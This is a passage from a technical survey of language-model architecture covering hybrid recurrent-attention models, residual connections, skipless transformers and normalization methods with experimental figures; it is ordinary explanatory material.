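Several things weaken this result somewhat. The team includes developers of xLSTM, and it trained both designs with a recipe adapted from its own 7-billion-weight model, although it tuned learning rates for some sizes. The transformers also improved slightly faster with compute. In fits without an irreducible loss term, their exponent was 0.050 against 0.047 for xLSTM at 22 tokens per weight, and the gap was smaller at most higher ratios. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, a difference of 0.003 changes the loss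 by a little under 3%, so xLSTM's lead could shrink at larger budgets. The study also measured only loss, not recall.

### What a fixed memory loses

To copy any random text exactly, a recurrent network must have a different state for each possible text. The largest ParaLSTM has 32 layers, each with two lists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, its state holds about 4.2 million bits, enough in principle for roughly 270,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By this count, a network trained on texts of 2,048 tokens has more than enough capacity to store one.

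In practice, recurrent networks lose details long before they reach that limit, because they must select what to store before a later question arrives, and new entries interfere with old ones. In a matrix memory, keys of length 128 can point in at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so a 128 × 128 matrix can hold at most 128 arbitrary values without interference. A network has many such matrices, but a long document also has many details. A transformer avoids the problem by storing keys and values for every token. If the transformer uses full-width keys and values, what it stores for a single token is as large as ParaLSTM's entire state.

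Two 2024 studies, *Repeat After Me* by Jelassi and colleagues and *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* by Waleffe and colleagues, found that in practice models with a fixed memory did worse than transformers at copying or retrieving text from their input. Mishra and colleagues found that the size of the state matters even among recurrent networks. In their tests of retrieval from real documents, nonlinear networks that store a list of numbers scored about 20 points below Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, which store matrices. They also report that these matrix-based networks remain well behind transformers.

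Gated DeltaNet reduces interference by changing how the network writes to its memory. It looks up the value already stored under the new key, then writes only the difference between that value and the new one. A repeated key therefore corrects the old entry instead of adding another value to it. This makes better use of the memory without enlarging it.

### Why large models mix the two

Attention is good at exact recall and recurrent layers take little compute, so an obvious compromise is to combine them. Mishra and colleagues tested networks with one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. In their models with 7 billion weights, a mixture of attention and Gated DeltaNet had a perplexity of 13.51 on Wikipedia text, compared with 14.94 for the pure transformer and 13.89 for Gated DeltaNet alone.

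They then replaced a single Gated DeltaNet layer with their own nonlinear design, M²RNN, which combines a matrix-sized state with a squashing function and still trains one step at a time. Perplexity fell to 13.07, and training speed stayed within 6% of the original mixture's. With five such layers, perplexity fell to 12.85. A few slow, nonlinear layers may therefore be worth having if the rest of the network trains in parallel.

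Several developers of large open models have settled on using attention in one of every four layers. Alibaba's Qwen team used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next and in a 2026 successor, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Before choosing, the team trained three models with 25 billion weights on 480 billion tokens. The pure transformer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. A version in which three-quarters of the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens averaged 51.2%, and the mixture with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8%. The team kept some full attention because it gives direct access to earlier tokens, which a fixed memory cannot exactly reproduce, and because it is particularly important for long texts.

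The developers of the Kimi models made a similar choice. *Kimi Linear* reports that a mixture of attention and a refined Gated DeltaNet, called Kimi Delta Attention, outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. The refinement lets each row of the memory matrix fade at its own rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on another model with the same three-to-one mixture, found that the refinement reduced loss by about 0.02 compared with ordinary Gated DeltaNet. Kimi (2026) has since used Kimi Delta Attention at a much larger scale in K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, where it again fills three of every four layers, according to arxiviq in *Kimi K3*.

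The Chinese company MiniMax went back to full attention. Its Text-01 model had mixed attention with a linear design called Lightning Attention, but the later M2, with 230 billion weights, uses full attention in every layer. Sun, the company's head of pre-training, explained the decision in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier mixture had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The team devised tests for this weakness and improved the mixture until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in bigger models. Sun also describes the software for linear designs as immature. Many of these designs leave chips idle while data loads, and they are more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, although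 Sun expects engineers to solve such problems.

This account is a reason for caution about the Qwen comparison, whose nine benchmarks include three on which MiniMax's mixture had looked fine. But MiniMax has published little data on the recurrent layers. The measurements in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) concern sliding windows, which limit some layers to nearby tokens. On one retrieval test, a sliding-window version and full attention both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the sliding-window version scored 72 and full attention scored 90. MiniMax had also converted these sliding-window versions from a model that began training with full attention. Sun suspects that such a model learns early how to look up distant text and can hardly change its method later. A mixture trained from scratch, like Qwen's or Kimi's, does not have that handicap.

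Sun argues that with unlimited compute nobody would bother with linear attention, and that its purpose is to save money. That fits the evidence from xLSTM, whose advantage in loss also came from operations that need less compute. Sparse attention is another way to reduce compute. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax has announced a form of it for its next model, M3. Late in training, the Qwen team replaced the full attention in its 2026 model with a sparse version that scores short blocks of earlier text and reads only the most relevant ones. Those layers need much less compute on a long document, but they can still retrieve any token in it.

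## Residual connections and ways to train without them

Almost all the recent language models described so far, whether their layers use attention or recurrence, rely on residual connections, or skips, which add a layer's input to its output. Their standard form comes from image recognition, where in 2015 it made it possible to train networks more than 100 layers deep. Researchers have since trained deep networks without residual connections, but usually more slowly or with more elaborate methods.

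### The deeper network that did worse

By 2015, better starting weights and normalization allowed researchers to train networks with tens of layers, and deeper networks generally recognized images better. But in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a plain network worse. They trained networks on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories and tested them on 50,000 others. A plain network with 34 layers misclassified 28.54% of the test images, while one with 18 layers misclassified 27.94%.

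The deeper network also made more errors on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. Copying the 18 trained layers and setting the other 16 to pass their input on unchanged would give a 34-layer network that did exactly as well as the shallower one. Gradient descent didn't find a solution that good, even when training ran three times as long.

He and colleagues changed what the layers had to learn. Around each pair of layers they added a connection, so that the pair's output became

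y = x + F(x)

where x is the input and F is whatever the two layers compute. To pass the input on unchanged, the pair now only has to make F zero, while a plain pair has to reproduce x through its weights and nonlinear functions. The addition needs no extra weights and almost no extra computation, so the two kinds of network are easy to compare fairly.

| Layers | Error, plain network | Error, residual network |
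|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Residual connections sped up early training in an 18-layer network but barely changed its final error. At 34 layers, they lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 categories, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while residual networks of the same depth averaged 6.6%. So the connections help more in deeper networks. The extra depth was useful, since a residual network with 152 layers brought the ImageNet error down to 21.43% with fewer operations per image than VGG-16, a leading 16-layer design of the year before.

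### What happens when many layers multiply

As in a recurrent network, the gradient is multiplied by a series of matrices as it travels back, but here there is one matrix per layer, called the layer's Jacobian, instead of one per token. In a residual network, each Jacobian J is replaced by I + J, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying these factors together gives I plus many other terms, so part of the gradient always arrives directly.

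Vanishing gradients were probably not the problem in 2015, however, because Kaiming He and colleagues checked the gradients in their plain networks and found that normalization kept them at a healthy size. Poor conditioning is a likelier cause. A poorly conditioned matrix stretches some directions much more than others, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest.

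If every Jacobian in a chain of 34 multiplies one direction by 0.1 and another by 0.05, the ratio between the two directions is 2 after one layer and 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, after all 34. Normalization can enlarge the whole product but cannot restore the balance between the directions. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, so it makes almost no progress along the directions that shrink most. This would fit He and colleagues' conjecture that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. With residual connections, the factors become 1.1 and 1.05, and the ratio after 34 layers is about 5.

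A related problem occurs in the forward pass. In a deep plain network, two different inputs tend to produce either nearly the same output or outputs whose distance apart has little to do with how different the inputs were, so the later layers have little to learn from.

Adding F(x) to x doesn't by itself keep signals at a steady size. If F(x) has the same variance as x and the two are uncorrelated, each addition doubles the variance, and 34 additions multiply it by about 17 billion. Multiplying F by 1/√L in a network with L blocks limits the total growth in variance to a factor of about 2.7. Normalizing the input to each F has a similar effect, which is one reason residual connections and normalization usually appear together.

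### Plain image networks

In 2018 Xiao and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers by initializing each layer with an orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix rotates its input without stretching any direction, so even the product of thousands of them begins well conditioned. But these networks trained much more slowly than residual ones, as Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*.

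In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) closed most of that gap with a method called Deep Kernel Shaping. It calculates how the similarity between two inputs changes as they pass through the untrained network, then shifts and rescales the input and output of each nonlinear function so that different inputs stay distinguishable through the final layer. It also keeps the functions from becoming too close to linear, since a nearly linear network learns little.

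On ImageNet, plain networks built this way trained about as fast as standard residual networks, though they did slightly worse on new images. To train that fast, they needed a stronger optimizer, such as K-FAC. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and K-FAC takes longer steps in directions where it estimates that the loss curves gently. This compensates for poor conditioning, which is part of what residual connections do. K-FAC was not enough without the reshaped functions. With ordinary gradient descent, Deep Kernel Shaping could replace normalization with little loss of speed, but only if the residual connections stayed.

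### Why attention needs more help

Transformers turned out to be harder to train without skips, because attention averages tokens. Suppose two tokens each give weight 0.7 to themselves and 0.3 to the other. Each layer then shrinks the gap between their values to 40% of its previous size, and after ten layers about 0.01% remains. A skip adds each token's own value back, which slows the loss and leaves about 3% of the gap relative to the tokens' average. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) shows that tokens converge even faster, at a doubly exponential rate, in a network made only of attention layers, and that skips counteract this.

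*Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) removed the two kinds of skip connection in a small image-reading transformer separately. On CIFAR-10, removing the skips around the feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, lowered accuracy by about 2%, while removing those around the attention layers lowered it by about 22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the transformer failed to train without its attention skips. Removing the skips from ConvMixer, a similar network that uses convolutions in place of attention, changed accuracy by less than 0.2%. Both networks were small, and a deeper ConvMixer might well need its skips, as the 2015 image networks did.

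Their explanation is again conditioning. An attention layer uses its input three times, to make the queries, keys and values, so the condition number of its output can grow with the cube of the input's. An input with a condition number of 10 could produce an output with one of 1,000. A feed-forward layer uses its input once and worsens the conditioning much less. The proof covers only a simplified attention without the softmax, but measurements on a trained network agree with it. The condition number of the attention output was around a million before the skip connection added the input back, and around a thousand afterwards.

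### Transformers without skips

Bobby He and colleagues were the first to train deep transformers with neither skip connections nor normalization. They chose how similar the tokens should be at each depth, then set each layer's initial attention so that the stack would produce that pattern. In their most successful version, nearby tokens start out more alike than distant ones. On two text datasets, these transformers matched the loss of standard ones after about five times as many training steps.

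He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, eliminated the delay. They trained an 18-layer model on computer code and replaced the table of attention weights, A, with

αI + βA − γC

Here C is a fixed table equal to A at the start of training, and α, β and γ are learned numbers that start at 1. The last two terms therefore cancel at first, and each token attends only to itself. Training was still slow until the researchers restricted how fast two of the layer's weight matrices could change, the one that produces the values and the one that combines the results of the parallel attention operations. Fixing both as identity matrices worked even better and meant they could be left out. After further changes that also removed the feed-forward skips, the model learned as much per step as a standard transformer, with 15% fewer weights and 16% faster processing.

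It is debatable whether this model really lacks skips. Without those two matrices, each attention operation outputs αX + βAX − γCX, where X is the layer's input. The first term is the input multiplied by a learned number, so the residual connection has moved inside the attention formula. The experiment mostly shows that the connection can work there with fewer parts around it. Bobby He and colleagues had already conceded that an earlier method of this kind "isn't strictly 'skipless'".

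More recent methods put the identity only into the starting weights, so training can move away from it. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) chose the initial attention weights so that each block's Jacobian would be well conditioned, without changing the architecture. The resulting transformers trained as efficiently as residual ones, but *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method struggles beyond about 12 layers.

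That second team reached 24 layers by adding KL Shampoo, an optimizer from the same broad family as K-FAC, and by making attention less sharply focused in deeper layers. They trained on about 13 billion tokens of web text and tested the models on eight sets of commonsense questions. The model without skips answered 43.5% correctly, and a residual model with the same optimizer answered 45.2%. Random guessing would score about 35%, so the skipless model beat chance by about 8.5 points and the residual model by about 10. The skipless model completed only 1.7 training steps per second, while a residual model with the standard optimizer, AdamW, completed 4.8. Much of this slowdown comes from KL Shampoo. With Muon, an optimizer that needs less computation, the skipless model completed 4.6 steps per second but ended with a higher loss.

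The skipless model's internal values contained fewer extreme outliers, so rounding hurt its performance less. With the weights stored in 8 bits and the values passing between layers in 6, it still scored 41.4%, while the residual model with the same optimizer fell to 34.8%, about the level of guessing. A developer working with very limited hardware might accept a slightly weaker model to get this robustness to rounding.

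*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (Zhang and Martens, 2026) replaces attention's weighted averages with rotations, which cannot shrink the differences between tokens. Without skip connections or normalization, the network matched a standard transformer's loss on test images of handwritten digits, the only data it was tested on. The method doesn't suit models that generate text from left to right.

### Whether a layer can absorb its own skip

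A skip connection around a linear layer is redundant once training is over. Since Wx + x = (W + I)x, an engineer can add the identity to the weight matrix and delete the connection. RepVGG, an image network from 2021, trains with extra connections and then merges them into its convolutions this way, so the finished network has no skips and runs faster.

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) proved in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* that the same trick generally fails for a transformer's feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear. Most current language models use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two quantities that both shrink with the input. When the input is ten times smaller, the layer's output is therefore about 100 times smaller, but the skip's contribution, x, is only ten times smaller. A gated layer therefore cannot reproduce the skip for small enough inputs, however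 wide the layer is.

Older feed-forward layers use ReLU or GELU without a gate. These layers can absorb a skip connection at the same width only for a vanishingly small set of weights, but a somewhat wider layer can do it. Both functions satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so a pair of hidden units can pass one number through unchanged. A layer with d inputs needs d additional units, which is 25% more if it started with the usual 4d.

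These proofs concern exact equality between layers without biases (constant offsets). Two layers that compute different functions can still be close enough for any practical purpose, and the proofs do not establish whether gradient descent can train a network without skips. They do show that the skip in a modern transformer is not just notation for something its feed-forward layers could already compute.

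### Replacing the sum with something richer

Most developers of large models have kept residual connections, and some have made them more elaborate. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum. As the sum grows, each layer's output becomes a smaller share of what later layers receive. The Kimi team calls this dilution, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. If 100 layers contribute equally, each supplies 1% of the total, and a later layer has no direct way to select any one layer's output.

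Hyper-connections, introduced by Zhu and colleagues in 2024, keep several running sums in parallel. At each layer, the network learns how to mix the sums, which ones to read from and where to write the result. But because a learned mixing matrix replaces the identity, a long chain of these matrices can again amplify or shrink signals. In 2025, Xie and colleagues addressed this with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, in which the mixing matrix has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Any product of such matrices also has these properties, so the chain cannot amplify the signal at any depth.

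In 2026 the Kimi team replaced the sum with attention over layers, under the name Attention Residuals. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is

a_l = α_(l,0)·v_0 + α_(l,1)·v_1 + … + α_(l,l−1)·v_(l−1)

where v_0 is the token's initial vector and the other v's are the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer has a learned query, which the network compares with a normalized copy of every earlier output, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights α. Plain addition is close to a special case. If all the weights are equal, the result is the ordinary sum divided by the number of terms, and the normalization at the start of the next layer cancels that division.

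The main drawback is memory use, because the network has to keep every earlier output, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. Block Attention Residuals uses less memory by adding up the outputs within each group of layers and applying attention only to the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses this version with groups of eight, counting attention and feed-forward layers separately. It reports that a naive implementation of the full method would triple the memory for values saved during training, but that recomputing the attention outputs avoids the increase.

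These designs refine networks that ordinary skip connections already make trainable. Developers are still looking for better versions. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, combines the Kimi team's idea with four parallel streams like those in hyper-connections.

### The function and the device

Deep networks can train without the operation x + F(x). The successful substitutes all keep signals and gradients well conditioned through many layers. Orthogonal starting weights do this directly, and Deep Kernel Shaping does it by adjusting the nonlinear functions. In skipless transformers, the attention layers must start close to the identity, or at least preserve the differences between tokens. Richer skip connections must also keep signals and gradients well conditioned, as the constraint on hyper-connections illustrates. The evidence therefore supports the view that very deep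 networks need this conditioning and that residual connections are one of several ways to provide it.

More compute alone would have been a poor substitute in 2015, since the 34-layer network was still worse than the 18-layer one after three times as much training. Researchers could have spent the extra compute on wider, shallower networks, but they would have lost whatever depth contributed. A different invention could have been a better substitute. If the only alternative had been the 2023 transformer method, which needs five times as much training, compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year would have covered the difference in about 14 months.

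That estimate assumes that somebody would have found the method on schedule. Orthogonal starting weights and K-FAC both existed by 2015, but nobody combined them with reshaped nonlinear functions until 2021. The researchers who did so were partly trying to explain why residual networks trained so well, so the theory behind the alternatives might have taken longer to develop without residual networks. But highway networks, which use a gated version of the same connection, appeared in the same year as the residual network, so a similar connection would have been the most likely replacement if He and colleagues had never published.

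## Normalization and its substitutes

Residual connections usually come with normalization, and researchers have tried just as hard to train networks without it. Several replacements match it in small and medium-sized models. But developers of large language models have kept normalization, and many have added more of it to make long training runs less likely to fail.

### Three ways to normalize

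Batch normalization and layer normalization share one formula:

y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a group of numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which let it restore a different scale or offset where that helps. In batch normalization, the group is one feature (one entry of a layer's output) across all the examples in a training batch. In layer normalization, it is all the features of a single token. RMSNorm also works on a single token but leaves out the mean:

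y = γ·x/√(mean of x² + ε)

Suppose a token has the four features (1, 3, 3, 9), with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε ignored. The mean is 4 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9, so layer normalization subtracts 4 and divides by 3, which gives (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67). The mean of the squares is 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.8). Multiplying all four features by 1,000 would change neither result.

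Now suppose the same four numbers are the values of one feature in four different images. Batch normalization also turns them into (−1, −0.33, −0.33, 1.67), but each result now depends on the other images. Changing the fourth image's value from 9 to 1 would change the second image's result from −0.33 to 1. This dependence causes problems when batches are small, and in language models it can leak information that the model is supposed to predict. Transformers therefore use layer normalization or RMSNorm.

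### The 2015 result and its explanation

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) tested the method on Inception, an image network with 13.6 million weights. The original Inception took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and adding batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million. Raising the learning rate fivefold, removing dropout and making several other changes to the training recipe cut it further to 2.1 million, about 14 times fewer than the original. An even higher learning rate raised the final accuracy to 74.8%.

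The larger figure is better known, but batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of only 2.3. It also made some of the other changes possible, since the original network's weights grew without limit when the learning rate was raised fivefold. Other changes, such as shuffling the training images more thoroughly, might have helped without it. If steps are a rough measure of compute and compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the factor of 2.3 corresponds to a delay of about seven months, and the larger figure to just under two years.

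Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which are also changing during training, so it has to keep adapting to shifts in its inputs. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs should make them more stable, and it did in a small network that classified handwritten digits.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by putting the instability back. They trained VGG, an image network without residual connections, on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each batch normalization layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, making the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one and much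 better than the unnormalized one. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training.

They also measured covariate shift more directly, by checking how much a layer's gradient changed after the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalization left this change about the same or made it larger. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated with batch normalization and nearly identical without it, yet the normalized network trained far better.

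Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization smooths the loss, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step and training can use a higher learning rate. Other ways of rescaling the activations also smoothed the loss and worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on the exact formula.

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, disputed the importance of high learning rates. In residual networks trained with small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization, and far below the highest stable rate, but the normalized networks were more accurate. High learning rates helped only with large batches. Both accounts may be right for the networks studied, because De and Smith's explanation depends on residual connections, which VGG lacks.

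### Shrinking the residual branch

Without normalization, each residual block can double the signal's variance, in which case its branch F(x) supplies half of the total. If each branch normalizes its input, it adds only about 1 to the variance. By the hundredth block the signal's variance is about 100, so the branch supplies only about 1% of it. A deep normalized network therefore starts out close to one that passes its input on unchanged, which keeps the gradients stable.

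If that is the main benefit, shrinking the branches directly should work as well. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, had already done this by changing the starting weights. Their aim was for one training step to change the network's output by an amount that doesn't depend on its depth. Fixup has three rules:

1. Set the last layer of every branch, and the network's final classification layer, to zero.
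2. Multiply the starting weights of the other layers in each branch by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where L is the number of branches and m the number of layers in each. With 100 branches of two layers, the factor is 0.1.
3. Add one learned multiplier to each branch, and a learned offset before each layer.

With Fixup, networks of up to 10,000 layers did as well as batch-normalized ones after one pass through CIFAR-10, though limited compute ruled out more passes at that depth. The largest ImageNet model tested, a 101-layer residual network, had an error of 21.4% with Fixup and 20.8% with batch normalization. Both versions were trained with Mixup, a regularization method that trains on blends of images. Without Mixup, a 50-layer Fixup network was four percentage points worse than a batch-normalized one, even though Fixup networks fit their training images better. Much of batch normalization's benefit here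 was regularization, which other methods can supply. In a translation transformer, Fixup matched layer normalization at 29.3 BLEU.

De and Smith reduced the recipe to a single change, SkipInit, which multiplies each branch by a learned number that starts at zero. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies.

| Layers | Batch normalization | SkipInit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
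| 100 | 94.7% | 94.2% | failed to train |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 94.3% | failed to train |

Their largest ImageNet test used a 50-layer network. At a batch size of 256, SkipInit reached 74.9% accuracy and batch normalization 75.0%. At 4,096, SkipInit fell to 70.8% and Fixup to 73.0%, while batch normalization stayed at 74.9%. Adding dropout brought Fixup back to 74.8%. A method that works only with small batches makes it harder for developers to spread training over many chips.

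### Image networks without normalization

Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, set out to fix the large-batch problem. Their networks, called NFNets, compute

h + α·f(h/β)

in each block. The number α is small, typically 0.2, and β is the standard deviation that the designers expect h to have at that depth, so the network never has to measure it. NFNets also shift and rescale the weights of each convolution, which stops the average output from drifting upwards with depth. They therefore still normalize something, but it is the weights, and no image affects the result for another.

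The main addition was adaptive gradient clipping. For each unit in a layer, the training program compares the length of the gradient, ‖G‖, with the length of the unit's weights, ‖W‖. If the ratio ‖G‖/‖W‖ exceeds a threshold λ, the program replaces the gradient with

λ·(‖W‖/‖G‖)·G

If a unit's weights have length 2 and its gradient has length 0.1, the ratio of gradient to weights is 0.05. When λ is 0.01, that ratio is over the limit, so clipping shrinks the gradient to length 0.02. This limits how much one step can change the unit's weights relative to their current size. Ordinary clipping with one fixed limit also helped, but it needed retuning whenever the depth, batch size or learning rate changed.

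Adaptive clipping let earlier unnormalized networks train stably at a batch size of 4,096 and match or beat batch-normalized ones. The largest NFNets reached 86.5% on ImageNet, then a record for models trained on no other images. A smaller one matched EfficientNet-B7, a leading batch-normalized network, and trained 8.7 times as fast. Removing normalization explains only part of that speed-up, because EfficientNet's designers had minimized the number of operations rather than the training time on real chips. When trained on 300 million labelled images and then on ImageNet, NFNets clearly beat comparable batch-normalized networks, and the best reached 89.2%. Normalization was therefore replaceable in convolutional image networks, even at the highest level of performance available six years after its introduction.

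### Squashing each number separately

These methods transferred poorly to newer image-reading transformers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, tuned the learning rate for each method on a large one. Layer normalization scored 83.1%, Fixup 78.1% and SkipInit 75.6%. Their own replacement, Dynamic Tanh, scored 83.6%. It computes

y = γ·tanh(αx) + β

for each number separately, where α is one learned value per layer. They chose this function after plotting the inputs and outputs of layer normalization in trained transformers. For any single token the plot is a straight line, but tokens with large values have flatter lines, and together the points form an S-shaped curve like that of tanh. About 99% of the values lie on the nearly straight middle part, and the curve squashes the rest.

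With α at 0.5, Dynamic Tanh turns (1, 3, 3, 9) into roughly (0.46, 0.91, 0.91, 1.00). If the input were ten times larger, all four outputs would be almost exactly 1, nearly erasing the differences between the features. Layer normalization corrects for such a change in scale immediately, while Dynamic Tanh has to learn a smaller α. In trained networks, α closely followed the inverse of the input's standard deviation.

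The largest experiment used a version of Meta's language model LLaMA with 70 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens. Its loss was 1.45 with either Dynamic Tanh or RMSNorm, and its average score on 15 tests was also the same. With 7 billion weights, Dynamic Tanh's loss was 0.01 higher. But the language models using Dynamic Tanh needed an extra learned multiplier at the input and careful tuning of the starting value of α, which had to be smaller in wider models. Dynamic Tanh also did badly in older convolutional networks, reducing the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 76.2% to 68.9%.

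Chen, Lu and colleagues searched for a better function than tanh in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (December 2025). They found that it should be balanced around zero, have a limited range, respond to small inputs and never change direction. The best function they found was Derf, which replaces tanh(αx) with erf(αx + s), where erf is another S-shaped curve and s is a learned shift. Derf beat layer normalization 83.8% to 83.1% on a large vision transformer, and it improved the quality of generated images in models of three sizes.

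The only language model in that study was GPT-2 with 124 million weights, on which Derf and layer normalization tied at a loss of 2.94 and Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. Based on the irreducible loss of 1.9 and the exponent of 0.093 quoted earlier, which come from different web text, Dynamic Tanh would need roughly 1.4 times the compute to close that gap, a small advantage for layer normalization.

Derf's advantage elsewhere may not carry over to large language models. In all ten models that Chen and colleagues checked, the normalized version fit the training data best, so they attribute Derf's better test results to regularization. A language model trained on most of its text only once needs little regularization.

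### Why large language models keep normalization

Despite these substitutes and Deep Kernel Shaping, developers of large language models have treated normalization as necessary. Zhu and colleagues list LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that use RMSNorm.

Developers have also changed where they apply normalization. The original transformer normalized the running sum after each addition. Most later transformers normalize only the input to each branch, which makes training more stable, as Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) note in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. This fits De and Smith's analysis, because normalizing the sum shrinks the skip along with the branch. Some newer designs, including Google's Gemma 2, also normalize the output of each branch.

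Query-key normalization limits the size of attention scores. In the earlier example, "They" gave "dogs" a weight of 0.844. If training made all the queries and keys three times larger, the scores of 1, 0 and 3 would become 9, 0 and 27, and "dogs" would get practically all the weight. The softmax would pass back almost no gradient, so the layer could hardly correct itself. Applying RMSNorm to queries and keys with d entries keeps every score between −√d and √d, apart from the learned scale γ. Google researchers adopted a similar method in 2023 for an image-reading transformer with 22 billion weights, after models of about 8 billion had diverged within a few thousand steps. Alibaba's Qwen3 language models also use query-key normalization.

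A component like this can have a compute-equivalent gain close to 1 in every small experiment and still determine whether a large run finishes. The gain compares the losses of completed runs, so it leaves out the risk of failure. Suppose each training step without the component has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the run. An experiment of 10,000 steps then finishes about 90% of the time, and its final loss may be no worse than with it. A run of 500,000 steps finishes less than 1% of the time.

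Real failures also depend on network size. In De and Smith's table, leaving out both normalization and SkipInit lowered accuracy by half a percentage point at 16 layers and made training impossible at 100. Testing only the 16-layer network would have made normalization seem to matter little.

Engineers can usually salvage a failed run by returning to a saved copy and continuing with a lower learning rate, but lower rates can have drawbacks too. When De and Smith stabilized the signal in a 100-layer network just by dividing each block's output by √2, the network trained best at one-sixteenth of the learning rate that suited batch normalization and reached only 88.9% accuracy.

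The savings from removing normalization are modest by comparison. Zhu and colleagues found that Dynamic Tanh cut the training time of a 7-billion-weight model by about 8%. If a failed run had to be restarted from the beginning, that saving would be worthwhile only if the change raised the risk of failure by less than about 8 percentage points. Their 70-billion-weight run is encouraging, but it used only about 3 tokens per weight, and commercial models train for far longer. Large developers would therefore keep normalization even if a substitute were probably just as good, so their caution is weak evidence that normalization is irreplaceable.

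### Removing normalization during training

Kanavalau and colleagues tried a compromise, in which normalization is present early in training and then fades out. Their layer, TaperNorm, computes

g·RMSNorm(x) + (1 − g)·c·x

with an additional learned scale for each feature. The gate g starts at 1 and later falls smoothly to 0, while c is a constant chosen so that the two terms match as closely as possible when the change begins. At the end, only a fixed multiplication remains, which engineers can merge into the next weight matrix. In the largest model they trained from scratch, this made text generation 15 to 18% faster.

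That model had only 30 million weights. On the simple stories of TinyStories, models with 1 to 30 million weights ended with a loss 0.7 to 1.5% higher when every normalization layer except the last was gradually removed. The last layer keeps a model that already ranks the correct token first from lowering its loss just by making all its output scores larger. Removing that layer as well required an extra penalty to hold the scale steady, and raised the loss by 0.8 to 1.8%.

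Kanavalau and colleagues also removed normalization from already trained GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them. In the largest, GPT-2 XL, removing every normalization layer except the last raised the loss on web text from 2.48 to 2.51. This suggests that a transformer needs normalization more during training than afterwards, but the researchers say they have not shown whether the method works for training a model with billions of weights from scratch.

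Normalization may also protect a finished model from unusual inputs. Baroni and colleagues had already made a version of GPT-2 XL without layer normalization in 2025. Its loss was a normal 2.51 on web text but averaged 130 on the Pile, a more varied collection, because of a very small number of extreme sequences. The tapered versions avoided this, with losses of 2.53 and 2.65 compared with 2.47 for the original model. But large language models often produce extreme internal values, and nobody has yet tested tapering on a model where these are common.

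## Image recognition and the effect of training methods

Until 2020 the best image-recognition systems were convolutional networks, many of them based on the residual networks (ResNets) described above. Google researchers then applied the transformer to images, and within a few years it had replaced convolution in much of the field. But the image transformers were trained with new methods that also improved convolutional networks. Once researchers trained convolutional networks in comparable ways and modernized their layout, most of the transformer's lead in image recognition disappeared.

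### What convolution assumes

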